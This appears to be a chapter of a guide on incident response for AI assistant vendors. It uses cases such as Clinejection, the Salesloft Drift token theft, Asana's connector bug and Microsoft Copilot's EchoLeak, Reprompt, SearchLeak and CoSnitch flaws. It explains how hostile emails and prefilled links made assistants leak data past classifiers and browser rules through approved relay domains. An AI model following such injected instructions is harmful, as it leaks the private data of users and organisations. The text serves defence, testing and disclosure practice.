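The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. According to his *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he then emailed one of Cline's developers on 8 January, messaged its chief executive on 18 January and wrote to the company again on 7 February. Of these three follow-ups, only the last got a response, which was a ticket number. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly release process failed in ways that suggested someone was already using the flaw, though Khan could not tell whether it was an attacker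 or another researcher.

Khan published the details on 9 February. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), staff removed the vulnerable automation within 30 minutes and began replacing credentials. They replaced the tokens for two marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension. But they deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version, and left the exposed one active. They then checked a management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not display the exposed one.

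The next day an anonymous emailer told Khan that they had working credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that the old ones were no longer valid. It had also audited every release since 21 December and found no unauthorised ones. The audit showed that nobody had yet published with a stolen token, but it could not show that the tokens had stopped working.

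At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0. The program was identical to the previous version, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. The security company StepSecurity detected the suspicious release 14 minutes after publication, according to its report in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., marked the unauthorised one as deprecated seven minutes later and revoked the correct token. Users had been exposed for about eight hours.

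Cline said that "no malicious code was delivered" and that it found no access to user data. The security company Snyk, a partner of Cline, also calls the actual impact limited in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). OpenClaw is legitimate software, but it can run commands, read files and browse the web, and the people who received it had not asked for it. Cline's command-line version had about 90,000 downloads a week, so eight hours at a steady rate would be roughly 4,300 downloads. An attacker with the same token could have published much more harmful software.

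Cline removed the flaw 30 minutes after it became public, but took another eight days to revoke the token. Containment took 47 days from Khan's first report, because nobody acted on the report for 39 days and then nobody realised for eight days that an attempt to revoke the token had failed.

A drill could have tested most of the steps that went wrong. Staff could have sent a test report to the security address and timed the reply. Revoking a token and then trying to use it would have exposed the problem with the management page, as long as they had created the test token the same way as the real ones. A practice release to a test package in the middle of the night would have shown how soon anyone noticed and withdrew it. A tabletop exercise might well have missed the token problem, because participants could have said they would revoke the tokens without actually doing it.

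Cline now requires staff to confirm that a credential has been revoked by testing the credential itself. It has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens and removed the AI agent from its repository. When it published its post-mortem, it was setting up a formal process for handling vulnerability reports, with response deadlines.

### Salesloft Drift and the customers' own switches

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. To connect it with each customer's other systems, its owner, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens, which are credentials that let one service use another on a customer's behalf. Attackers entered Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and later took tokens from Drift's cloud environment. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to export data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which sells customer-management software. They didn't need to manipulate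 the chatbot. A Google analyst told The Record of at least 700 victims.

Announcements in Salesloft's *Trust Center* show that the company contained the attack in stages. On 20 August, the day it detected the problem, it worked with Salesforce to revoke all active tokens connecting Drift to Salesforce. But the thefts had begun 12 days earlier, and the last known one was two days before the revocation.

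The revocation also covered only Drift's connections to Salesforce. Salesloft initially told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that they were not affected. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection eight days after the first revocation. Elastic had not been notified but investigated anyway, and found that one email account had been exposed through Drift Email.

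Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, 16 days after the first revocation. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated for Salesloft, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. In its first notice, Salesloft had asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce immediately. Reconnecting created new tokens before Salesloft had secured the environment that stored them. Salesloft did not report any theft of the new tokens, but securing the environment first would have been safer.

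Cloudflare (2025), an internet-services company that used Drift, reported that on 17 August the attacker exported the text of its customer-support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. If the export had set off the first alert, even the fictional vendor's best containment time of 30 minutes would have been too slow. But the attacker had first logged in four and a half days earlier, and an alert then would have left enough time for even the slowest version in the table. The attacker deleted the export job afterwards, but Cloudflare could still reconstruct it from the remaining logs.

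Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to other products, but some customers had made the connection with API keys that they managed themselves. Those customers had to revoke each key in the other product. Taking Drift offline would not have stopped a thief from using a copied key.

Customers could also act on their own. The software company Workday learned of the problem on 23 August, disconnected Drift and invalidated its tokens. Cloudflare disabled Drift's user account, revoked its secrets and removed all of Salesloft's software, partly in case the attacker could get back in through an old session. It also disconnected every other third-party product from its Salesforce account. Individual customers can decide to accept the disruption from such broad precautions, which a vendor could hardly impose on everyone.

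But customers have to know they have a reason to use their switches. Salesloft's revocation on 20 August protected Cloudflare three days before Cloudflare learned that the incident affected it. Vendor-wide controls also protect customers that have no security team or whose administrators are asleep. An assistant should therefore have vendor controls for emergencies and customer controls that can be used at any time without a support request.

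Salesforce also disabled Drift's connections to Salesforce products on 28 August. As a precaution, it then disconnected Salesloft's separate sales platform, where investigators had found no sign of malicious activity. Users could still make calls and send emails from the platform, but records no longer synchronised and sales forecasts became inaccessible. Salesloft restored that connection in early September, and customers then had to reconcile the data that had diverged. Drift returned on 16 September after 11 days offline, but some of its integrations took longer.

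### Asana: one server to switch off

On 1 May 2025, Asana released a server that used the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI applications to other software. A bug in the server could show one organisation's data to users from another. In a notice to customers quoted by UpGuard (2025), Asana said it found the bug on 4 June and immediately took the server down. It added that the problem did not result from a hack.

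It is unclear whether Asana acted within minutes of finding the bug or took until the next day. A copy of Asana's status updates in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) shows that the company first announced the outage on 5 June and described it as maintenance. SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) also gives 5 June as the start of the shutdown.

In either case, Asana contained the whole problem much faster than Salesloft did, largely because all the affected requests passed through one server that Asana controlled and no thief was holding copied tokens. Customers' administrators could also block AI applications from connecting to their workspace, according to Asana's documentation. But they had no reason to do so until they knew about the bug, and Asana didn't notify customers until 16 June.

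The server came back on 17 June, about 12 days after the first status update. Asana had fixed the code sooner, but it also reset every connection, so each customer had to reconnect manually and could decide whether to use the connector again. The outage affected only customers who had opted in to a feature that was about a month old, so Asana could keep it offline with relatively little disruption. A vendor whose customers rely on its assistant all day would find a 12-day outage much harder to accept.

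Shutting down the server could not retrieve data that users had already seen, so Asana asked customers to review what they had accessed through the connector and immediately delete anything that belonged to another organisation. Deleting the data limited further exposure, but anyone who did so without first recording what it was also destroyed evidence of whose information had leaked.

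## Repairing the flaw and checking that the repair holds

Before the fictional vendor turns message-sending back on, it needs a repair that will also stop the next hostile email, which will probably be worded differently.

### Why blocking one wording is not a repair

Microsoft was using classifiers, programs trained to recognise injected instructions, to protect Microsoft 365 Copilot when researchers at the security company Aim found EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains that the team got past the classifiers by writing the attack email as if its instructions were for the human recipient, without mentioning AI or Copilot.

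Business email is full of requests to find, compile and send things. A classifier strict enough to flag every hostile request of this kind would also flag a supplier's request for last month's figures. Ravia adds that good collections of real injection attempts are scarce, so developers have little to train a classifier on.

In a comment on Ravia's article, the software developer Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. All of them needed access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out, and blocking one email leaves all three conditions in place.

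### Five kinds of repair

Some repairs make an attack less likely to succeed. Others remove one of the assistant's abilities, so that even an attacker who controls the model can't use it.

| Repair | What it changes | What an attacker can still try | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for known text | The odds, for wordings close to the known one | Rewording | Small if the filter is narrow |
| Retrained classifier | The odds, for a family of similar wordings | A wording unlike the training examples | Some legitimate mail is blocked |
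| Model update | The odds, across many attacks | Adapting to the new model | Behaviour may change elsewhere in the product |
| Narrower permissions | Capability: some data and actions are out of reach | Misusing whatever is still permitted | Less complete answers |
| Removal of an outbound channel | Capability: data can't leave that way | Another channel, or a false answer | Loss of a feature |

The first three depend on a model or classifier judging text correctly, while the last two rely on ordinary code, which can block a request however persuasive the email was. For example, the fictional vendor could let the assistant send messages only within the customer's own organisation. A hostile email might still make the model try to send a message to an outside address, but the software would block it. Employees would have to send external mail themselves, and an attacker could still use the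 assistant to mislead their colleagues.

In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) compared eight defences against the steps of that attack. They expect four to stop data from leaving automatically. Three of these control where data can go, through limits on which web addresses may appear, strict browser rules, and a relay that fetches only approved images. The fourth is human approval. They expect labelling outside text as untrusted to help against earlier steps but not to stop the leak by itself. They based these expectations on published accounts and did not run experiments.

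Removing a channel works only if the vendor finds every version of it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Deep Research that browser rules would not have stopped. A hostile email made the assistant collect data from a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the assistant's servers, so it never passed through the user's browser, and the customer's monitoring could also miss it. The attack succeeded in all of the researchers' repeated tests.

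### EchoLeak: a first fix that was not enough

Aim's researchers spent about three months studying how Copilot worked before they found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. When an employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve an attacker's email along with internal documents, follow the instructions in the email and put confidential data into the web address of an image. The employee's browser would automatically try to load the image, which would send the data out.

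Microsoft had safeguards at several of these steps, including the classifiers. Copilot removed external links from its answers but missed some ways of writing them. Browser rules allowed images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain would fetch content from other addresses on request. Ravia's team had also found a route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, though the user had to accept an invitation first. Repairing only the Teams service would have left that route open.

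*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further security problems around the flaw in May. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft reserved a CVE number on 9 April. It published the entry on 11 June, the day Aim disclosed the attack. Reddy and Gujral date the completed fix to May. The repair therefore took about four months, and disclosure came in the fifth month.

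Microsoft told Goldman that it had fixed the issue before customers were affected, that customers did not need to do anything, and that it was adding further layers of defence. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some links and images from incoming external content. Aim also knew of no affected customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Most of this assurance depends on Microsoft, because no customer could have searched the whole service for the attack. An attacker could also use the email to tell Copilot not to mention it, so a victim would have had little reason to complain.

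Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side" for such a flaw. He attributed part of the delay to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem. Aim sells protection for AI products and benefits from attention to such flaws, but it also kept its research private until Microsoft had finished the repair. Gruss's explanation is plausible for the first flaw of its kind but would be less convincing for later ones.

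The delay also left customers exposed. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. Removing all images from Copilot's answers would probably have stopped the automatic version while Microsoft worked on a fuller repair, though it would have made some answers less useful. An attacker could still have tried to get the user to click a link.

### Reprompt and SearchLeak: one class or several defects?

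Researchers at Varonis, a data-security company, later found three more flaws in Microsoft's assistants. *Reprompt* and *CoSnitch* (2026) each describe a flaw in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and *SearchLeak* (2026) describes one in the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

| Flaw | How hostile text got in | Safeguard that failed | How data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email that Copilot retrieved | Classifiers, link removal and browser rules | An image request relayed by Teams |
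| Reprompt | A link that filled in the prompt | A check that covered only the first web request | Web addresses that Copilot fetched |
| SearchLeak | A link that filled in the prompt | A clean-up step that ran after the browser had begun displaying the answer | An image request relayed by Bing |
| CoSnitch | A link that filled in the prompt | The need for the user to submit it | Web addresses that Copilot fetched |

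The same parts recur across these flaws, so repairing one can help show where to find the next. Varonis had used links that fill in the prompt against Copilot Personal, and was surprised when they also worked against the enterprise product, which was supposed to have stronger safeguards. Varonis wrote on its Reprompt page that the Reprompt flaw did not affect enterprise customers. That may be true of the complete attack, but the enterprise product did have the same entry route.

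The route for getting data out was also predictable. In 2025 Ravia published the list of domains approved for images, which included Bing as well as Teams. A year later SearchLeak used Bing much as EchoLeak had used Teams. A search for every approved service that fetches web addresses at an outsider's request might have found the Bing route before Varonis did.

However, the failed checks contained different mistakes, and Varonis doesn't report that any attack worked again after its flaw was repaired. Two research teams found all four flaws, and Varonis had good reason to look for more examples of something that had already worked, so the pattern partly reflects where people looked. Still, the flaws are best described as separate defects that allow the same class of attack to recur. Microsoft can fix each defect and still face this class of attack, because Copilot continues to combine outside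 text with private data.

Microsoft's notices are little help in deciding. Its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) calls SearchLeak critical, fully mitigated and not exploited, and classifies it as command injection. Microsoft put CoSnitch in the same category, but put EchoLeak in a broader one that also covers SQL injection, which has a standard remedy. The titles are even less help, because EchoLeak, SearchLeak and a separate entry that Microsoft published on 7 May 2026 all have the same one.

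Repairs did not become noticeably faster as the attacks became more familiar. The news site The Next Web reports that Varonis disclosed Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025 and that Microsoft patched it in January 2026, about five months later. The CoSnitch repair took about eight months, from December 2025 to 18 August 2026. Microsoft's notice credits three finders for CoSnitch, including one of its own employees. Neither Microsoft nor Varonis knew of any exploitation, but an attacker may also find a flaw that several people can find.

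CoSnitch also shows why a vendor may need to remove what an attack left behind as well as fix the flaw. The researchers used a web page to plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, and the instructions stayed there even if the user changed passwords. Fixing the flaw that let the instructions in would not delete them.

### Regression testing

A regression test checks that a change has not brought back an old flaw or broken something that worked. The vendor keeps a fixed collection of cases and runs it before each release. Reddy and Gujral recommend adding every attack that testers discover.

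The fictional vendor's attack cases would start with the original email. Staff would add reworded and translated versions, the same instructions in documents and calendar invitations, and cases for every other channel through which data might leave. They should run the cases against every product that shares the affected component. Microsoft might have caught SearchLeak's entry route by running a test from Copilot Personal on its enterprise search after learning of Reprompt.

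The test software should record what the assistant did instead of relying on its answer. An assistant can produce a harmless summary after sending a file to an attacker, or repeat a hostile instruction without following it. The vendor should also run the same attacks on the unrepaired version. If the attacks fail there too, their failure after the repair is very little evidence that the repair worked.

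Ordinary-use cases test whether the repaired assistant still handles legitimate email. They should include emails that resemble attacks, such as a customer asking for a contract or an IT department giving instructions about passwords. Without these cases, a vendor could pass every attack case by making the assistant refuse to read email. If each of the 2,000 customers has the assistant read 500 emails a day, even a filter that wrongly blocks only one email in a thousand will block 1,000 legitimate emails daily.

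Testing a removed capability is simpler. If ordinary code should reject every message to an outside address, staff need a complete list of routes to the sending tool. They can then try each route and check that the code rejects the message. They don't need to repeat each attempt hundreds of times, because the code gives the same result every time.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the fictional vendor runs 300 attack attempts against a repaired classifier and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same probability of success, p, the probability of seeing no successes is

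(1 − p)³⁰⁰

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

The vendor can therefore rule out a success rate above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick approximation of this limit. The true rate may be far lower, perhaps zero, but the test cannot establish that.

If an attacker sent one email to each of 2,000 customers, a 1% success rate would produce about 20 successes. To lower the upper bound on the success rate to 1 in 2,000, the vendor would need about 6,000 trials without a successful attack. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If none of 1,000 ordinary emails is wrongly blocked, the upper bound on the false alarm rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 wrongly blocked emails per million.

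The trials must also be independent. If the vendor tests 30 wordings ten times each, and each wording either always works or never does, the 300 trials provide only 30 useful observations, and the upper bound rises to about 9.5%. Running one wording 300 times would show staff how reliably the repair stops that wording, but they would learn very little about others.

Even 300 independent wordings give an optimistic bound, because an attacker doesn't choose wordings at random and can look for one that the vendor's tests missed. If 99 out of every 100 wordings never work and the other works 90% of the time, the average success rate is 0.9%, which 300 clean trials would not rule out. An attacker who finds the effective wording can send it to all 2,000 customers and expect about 1,800 successes.

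Trying many wordings may be easy for an attacker. If 1% of wordings work, someone who tries 100 has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that works. An attacker with an account on the same assistant can test wordings privately on their own data before emailing any victim.

### Learning from a few attacks

Rapid response means trying to retrain a defence before an attacker can make much use of a new technique. Peng, Michael and colleagues developed the approach in *Rapid Response* (2024). They gave a language model one example of each attack technique, had it generate many similar ones, and trained a classifier on these to recognise the technique instead of the single example. The attacks' success rate fell more than 240-fold for the kinds used in training and more than 15-fold for a separate set of variations.

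Those experiments are now two years old and concerned jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model. Prompt injection is probably harder to classify, since a hostile email can ask for something that would be normal coming from the user. The gap between the two results also shows that a classifier can do very well on close variants of a known attack and much less well on more distant ones, which attackers have every reason to look for.

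Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested this kind of adaptation in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) by tailoring attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original publications had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The earlier tests had largely used attacks that were not designed to beat the specific defence.

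Rapid response is still useful despite these results, because a hosted vendor can adapt too. It can update one classifier for all its customers, and an attacker who has to find a new wording every day will do less harm than one who can reuse the same email for months. But the vendor can learn only from attacks it detects, and a careful attacker may send a few emails to valuable targets without the vendor ever seeing an example. SearchLeak, in 2026, is a similar warning from practice, because Varonis took an entry route it already knew and found new ways around the enterprise product's defences.

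The fictional vendor could use a retrained classifier to reduce attacks while it keeps outside sending disabled. If it restored outside sending with only the classifier as protection, a 1% error rate would lead to leaked files. With a separate control on recipients, many of the same errors would lead only to rejected messages.

### What a vendor can promise

A vendor can commit to a deadline for containment because it controls most of the steps and can measure them. It may not know how long a complete repair will take until it understands the flaw, and EchoLeak shows that a vendor may find more work to do even after finishing the first fix.

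A strict deadline for complete repair could also make customers less safe. Staff with one day left would be tempted to block only the reported wording, confirm that the original attack fails and close the case. A better promise is that, by the deadline, the vendor will either have a repair that passes its tests or keep the affected feature disabled. The vendor can always keep that promise, although it may lose customers if the feature is disabled for months.

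A vendor can promise to close the reported attack route, test related routes and repeat the tests after each model update. It can also promise a control outside the model for the actions that would cause the most harm. It should not promise that prompt injection will never work again.

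## Notifying customers and authorities

The fictional vendor shouldn't wait for a tested fix before telling anyone about the attack. By the end of the first day, it has disabled message-sending, preserved its logs and found 140 customers who received the hostile email. Those customers need information sooner than the public or a regulator does, and they need different details.

### Four communications

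| Communication | Who sends it | What starts the clock | What the sender can know by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | The vendor, to customers the attack may have reached | Evidence linking a customer to the attack, or whatever trigger the contract sets | Which assistants read the hostile text and what they could reach, but often not what left |
| Public vulnerability notice | The vendor, sometimes together with the researcher who found the flaw | Usually a finished repair or an agreed publication date | The product, the severity and any known exploitation |
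| Report to an authority | Whichever organisation the law names, often the customer | Usually awareness of the incident, as the law defines it | The type of incident and a first estimate of its effects |
| Final account of causes | The vendor, to customers and sometimes to authorities | The end of the investigation, or a legal deadline | The cause, the sequence of events, the repair and any permanent gaps in the evidence |

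A public notice can't replace an early warning, because it describes a flaw but doesn't identify whose data an attacker could have reached. Publishing the notice before the flaw is fixed can also help attackers. The vendor can send a warning earlier because it chooses who receives it and can leave out how the attack works.

The notification trigger, the event that starts the clock, matters as much as the deadline. If the trigger is confirmed harm, only the three customers with suspicious outbound requests are likely to hear anything soon. The nine others whose assistants read the email could wait weeks while investigators go through their sessions. If the trigger is any suspicion, customers will hear about every odd alert. A reasonable compromise is to warn customers once there is evidence that the attack reached them, even if nobody knows whether it succeeded. All 140 customers would then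 get a message on the first day.

Delays also add up along the supply chain, even when no single company is especially slow. If a model provider takes two days to tell the vendor, the vendor takes two days to tell a customer, and the customer takes the 72 hours that EU data-protection law allows, the authority hears about the attack a week after the provider did.

### What the first message should contain

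In September 2026, CISA and five other agencies published *Communicating Under Pressure*, guidance for service providers on announcing outages, including those caused by attackers. It recommends opening with the affected systems, the scope and the known cause rather than reassurances, and avoiding vague terms such as "service degradation". It also advises providers to state what they don't know and to tell customers what to do, or that they needn't do anything.

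An assistant's users need some further details, above all what the session could reach. The fictional vendor might write this to one of the nine customers:

> On 6 May your assistant read an email containing an attacker's instructions. We have found no suspicious message leaving your organisation, but we have not ruled out a leak or an altered answer from the assistant. In that session, the assistant could read one employee's mailbox and 4,100 shared files, and could send messages in that employee's name. The attached list names the employee and the files. At 09:50 today we turned off the assistant's ability to send messages for all customers. We have also blocked this email, but a reworded copy could still get through. We ask you to quarantine the email without deleting it, keep your mail and audit logs from 31 March onwards, and check any document the assistant edited on 6 May. The attack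 may have begun on 31 March, but our logs start on 15 April, so we cannot tell whether your assistant read the email between those dates. We will write again by 17:00 tomorrow, even if we have nothing new to report.

The request to keep logs is the most urgent part of the notice, because the customer's records may expire while the vendor is still investigating. The list of files lets the customer judge how serious the attack was, since only the customer knows that one of the 4,100 files the session could open contains the terms of a merger.

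The three customers with suspicious outbound requests should also hear where each request went and what it appeared to contain. The 128 whose assistants have no record of reading the email mainly need help finding and quarantining it. The other 1,860 can get a shorter notice explaining why message-sending has stopped and which period the logs don't cover.

The notice creates a risk specific to AI assistants. If the vendor pastes the hostile email into its warning, the customer's assistant may read the warning and follow the instructions in it. The vendor should identify the email by its sender, subject line and delivery time, and share the full text only through a channel that no assistant reads. An attacker who can read a customer's mailbox may also see the warning, so the vendor needs a phone number or another separate way to reach the customer's security staff. CISA recommends testing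 such backup channels regularly.

Vendors should delay sharing some technical details. According to the guidance, such details can help attackers target other customers with similar systems, and too much openness during an active attack can hinder the investigation. Customers can search their records using a sender's address and a date, without knowing how the attack's wording got past the vendor's classifier.

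### When the vendor fixes a flaw silently

A vendor can repair a hosted assistant without its customers noticing. Microsoft fixed the audit-log flaw in Copilot without notifying customers, on the grounds that they would receive the fix automatically.

There are decent reasons for this policy. Customers can't install a repair that exists only on the vendor's servers, and the 2026 surge in vulnerability reports has already given them more notices than many can read. A notice could also draw attention to related flaws that the vendor hasn't yet found. An early announcement of EchoLeak, for example, might have helped attackers find the further problems that Microsoft was still repairing.

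Microsoft has become somewhat more open. In June 2024 it said it would publish CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to install. In line with this policy, EchoLeak and SearchLeak, both critical, later received public entries, while the audit-log flaw, which Microsoft rated "important", did not. But severity is a poor guide to whether customers need to know about a flaw, because a moderately severe flaw in a log can change the result of every investigation that relied on that log.

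After a server-side repair, "No action needed" is justified if it means that the customer is safe from now on, but not if it means that there is no reason to check for past attacks. The repair doesn't remove a hostile email from a mailbox, an instruction from the assistant's memory or a false figure from a report already sent to a client. The vendor may know of no exploitation because there was none, or because its detector missed it.

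Late notices also limit how far back customers can check. When Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak in June 2025, a customer with the default 180 days of Copilot audit records could look back only to mid-December 2024, about a month before Aim reported the flaw. With each further month of delay, the customer would have lost another month of records.

A better notice for a silent fix would give the dates when the flaw existed, what the vendor searched for and how far back its logs went. It would also describe any trace an attack would have left in the customer's records. If an attack would have left none, the vendor should admit that to save customers a pointless search. Most customers could read such a notice in a few minutes and decide they didn't need to do anything.

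### Legal duties to report

Six laws are most likely to matter to a vendor with customers in Europe and the United States. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data. NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive, and DORA applies to financial firms. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, the AI Act covers AI systems, and California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most powerful models.

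| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The data controller, usually the customer. A processor, usually the vendor, must tell the controller | A personal data breach. The controller need not report one that is unlikely to put people at risk | Controller: 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible. Processor: without undue delay | In force; EU institutions are negotiating changes |
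| NIS2, Article 23 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud services | A significant incident, such as severe disruption or considerable damage to others | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness, fuller report within 72 hours, final report a month after that | In force through national laws |
| DORA, Article 19 | Banks, insurers and other financial entities | A major incident affecting their information technology | 4 hours after classifying it as major, normally within 24 hours of awareness; later updates and a final report | In force since January 2025 |
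| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of products with digital elements sold in the EU | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness and fuller report within 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or for incidents a month after the 72-hour report | Reporting duty in force since 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Original start date 2 August 2026; amendments to the high-risk timetable may change it |
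| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident, such as catastrophic harm or a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |

EU member states agreed a position on simpler data-protection and cyber-reporting rules on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the Council wants longer deadlines and a review of which breaches organisations must report, but that no obligation has changed yet. The EU institutions will negotiate next. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules, so a vendor should check which date applies to its type of system.

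The newest reporting duty in force comes from the Cyber Resilience Act. A manufacturer files each report once, on an online platform that passes it to the relevant national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that the time limit for reporting starts when the manufacturer becomes aware of active exploitation or a severe incident. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. The Act covers a hosted assistant if it is part of a product that customers install, such as a phone app that can't work without the vendor's servers, but may not cover a service that customers use only through a browser.

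### Attacks that fit only some of the definitions

On the public facts, EchoLeak would trigger none of the six duties. Nobody is known to have exploited it, so there was no known breach of a customer's personal data and no significant incident. It also would not have counted as actively exploited under the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires exploitation by a malicious actor. A critical flaw in a widely used assistant can remain open for months while nobody has a clear legal duty to report it.

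The attack on the fictional vendor's customers is more serious but still fits only some definitions. If the three outbound requests carried personal data, each of the three customers probably has to assess a GDPR breach, and the vendor has to tell them without undue delay. European data-protection authorities generally treat a customer as aware of a breach once its vendor has informed it, so the customer's 72-hour reporting deadline runs from then. A slow vendor still makes the people whose data leaked wait longer to find out.

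NIS2 would probably apply if the assistant counts as a cloud service. Under the EU's 2024 rules for such services, a compromise of data through suspected malicious action counts as a significant incident however few customers it affects. A complete outage of more than 30 minutes also counts, so suspending the whole assistant could by itself create a duty to report. DORA would require a report only if one of the three customers is a financial firm and the incident meets the criteria for a major one. The firm would file that report, but could hardly write it without the vendor's help.

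Article 73 of the AI Act and SB 53 are unlikely to apply. An assistant that summarises mail is not normally a high-risk system under the Act. A system that ranks job applicants normally is, but a hidden line in a CV that raises one applicant's score would not necessarily be a serious incident. SB 53 requires incident reports only for much more serious events, and it defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, says it addresses catastrophic risks and exempts smaller companies from unnecessary burdens.

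Asana's 2025 bug involved no attacker, but showing one organisation's personal data to another can still be a GDPR breach. If someone tampered with a release today, as happened to Cline in February 2026, the developer might have to report a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act even if the tampering didn't affect personal data.

Model providers face separate expectations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It asks signatories to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, found no published framework for such reports at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Its review cites company documents up to October 2025. Anthropic later published a compliance framework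 that covers its response to safety incidents.

A vendor can't work all this out within 24 hours of an attack. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend matching each AI system to the reporting rules that may apply to it during the first 30 days of building a response programme. The fictional vendor could also record which of its 2,000 customers are banks and which hold personal data from the EU, since those customers' deadlines depend on its messages. A serious attack may still fall outside every law on the list, so the vendor also needs its own threshold for telling customers.

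### Voluntary sharing and the JCDC playbook

A hostile email that works against one vendor's assistant may work against another's. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about such attacks through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership with companies and foreign agencies. CISA used tabletop exercises to help develop the playbook.

Under the playbook, a company that discovers an attack on an AI system, or a flaw in one, sends CISA a description and technical details, such as suspicious addresses, and marks how widely CISA may share them. CISA analyses the report, compares it with what it already knows and can warn other partners. The fictional vendor could share the web address from the hostile email so that other vendors could search their own logs for it. CISA stressed when it released the playbook that sharing is voluntary, so there is no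 deadline. Sharing doesn't replace any report that the law requires.

It is unclear how much companies still use the playbook, and the conditions for using it have worsened. It relies partly on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that a stopgap measure preserves those protections only until 11 December 2026, and that industry groups want them extended to 2035. If the protections lapse, companies could still share this information, but their lawyers would have more reason to object.

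CISA also has fewer people to handle what it receives. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the agency's workforce, have left or lost their jobs since the start of the Trump administration. CISA planned to hire about 300 replacements, and in October it set out a year-long review of its capabilities. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA was missing from public discussions of the administration's new AI task force. CISA may still follow the playbook, but a vendor should check that its JCDC contact still responds before relying on that contact in an emergency.

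Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also signed an agreement through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers risks to national security and public safety, so it might not apply to a leak from a few companies' mailboxes. The Future of Life Institute found few details of how it works in practice.

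### Early notice or accurate notice

Late notification can leave customers with less evidence and less time to respond. Asana's customers spent 12 days without knowing that other organisations might have seen their data. If a customer keeps mail logs for only 30 days, it can lose 40% of the records it could have saved at the start of a 12-day delay. It also can't revoke its keys or warn its clients during that time.

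False alarms waste customers' time. If every warned customer spends four hours checking its records, warning all 2,000 takes 8,000 hours of staff time, while warning only the 140 that received the hostile email takes 560. Customers who find nothing may read the next warning less carefully. A vendor may also misjudge the cause at first. During the November 2025 outage that helped to inspire CISA's guidance, Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected an attack, but the cause was an oversized configuration file.

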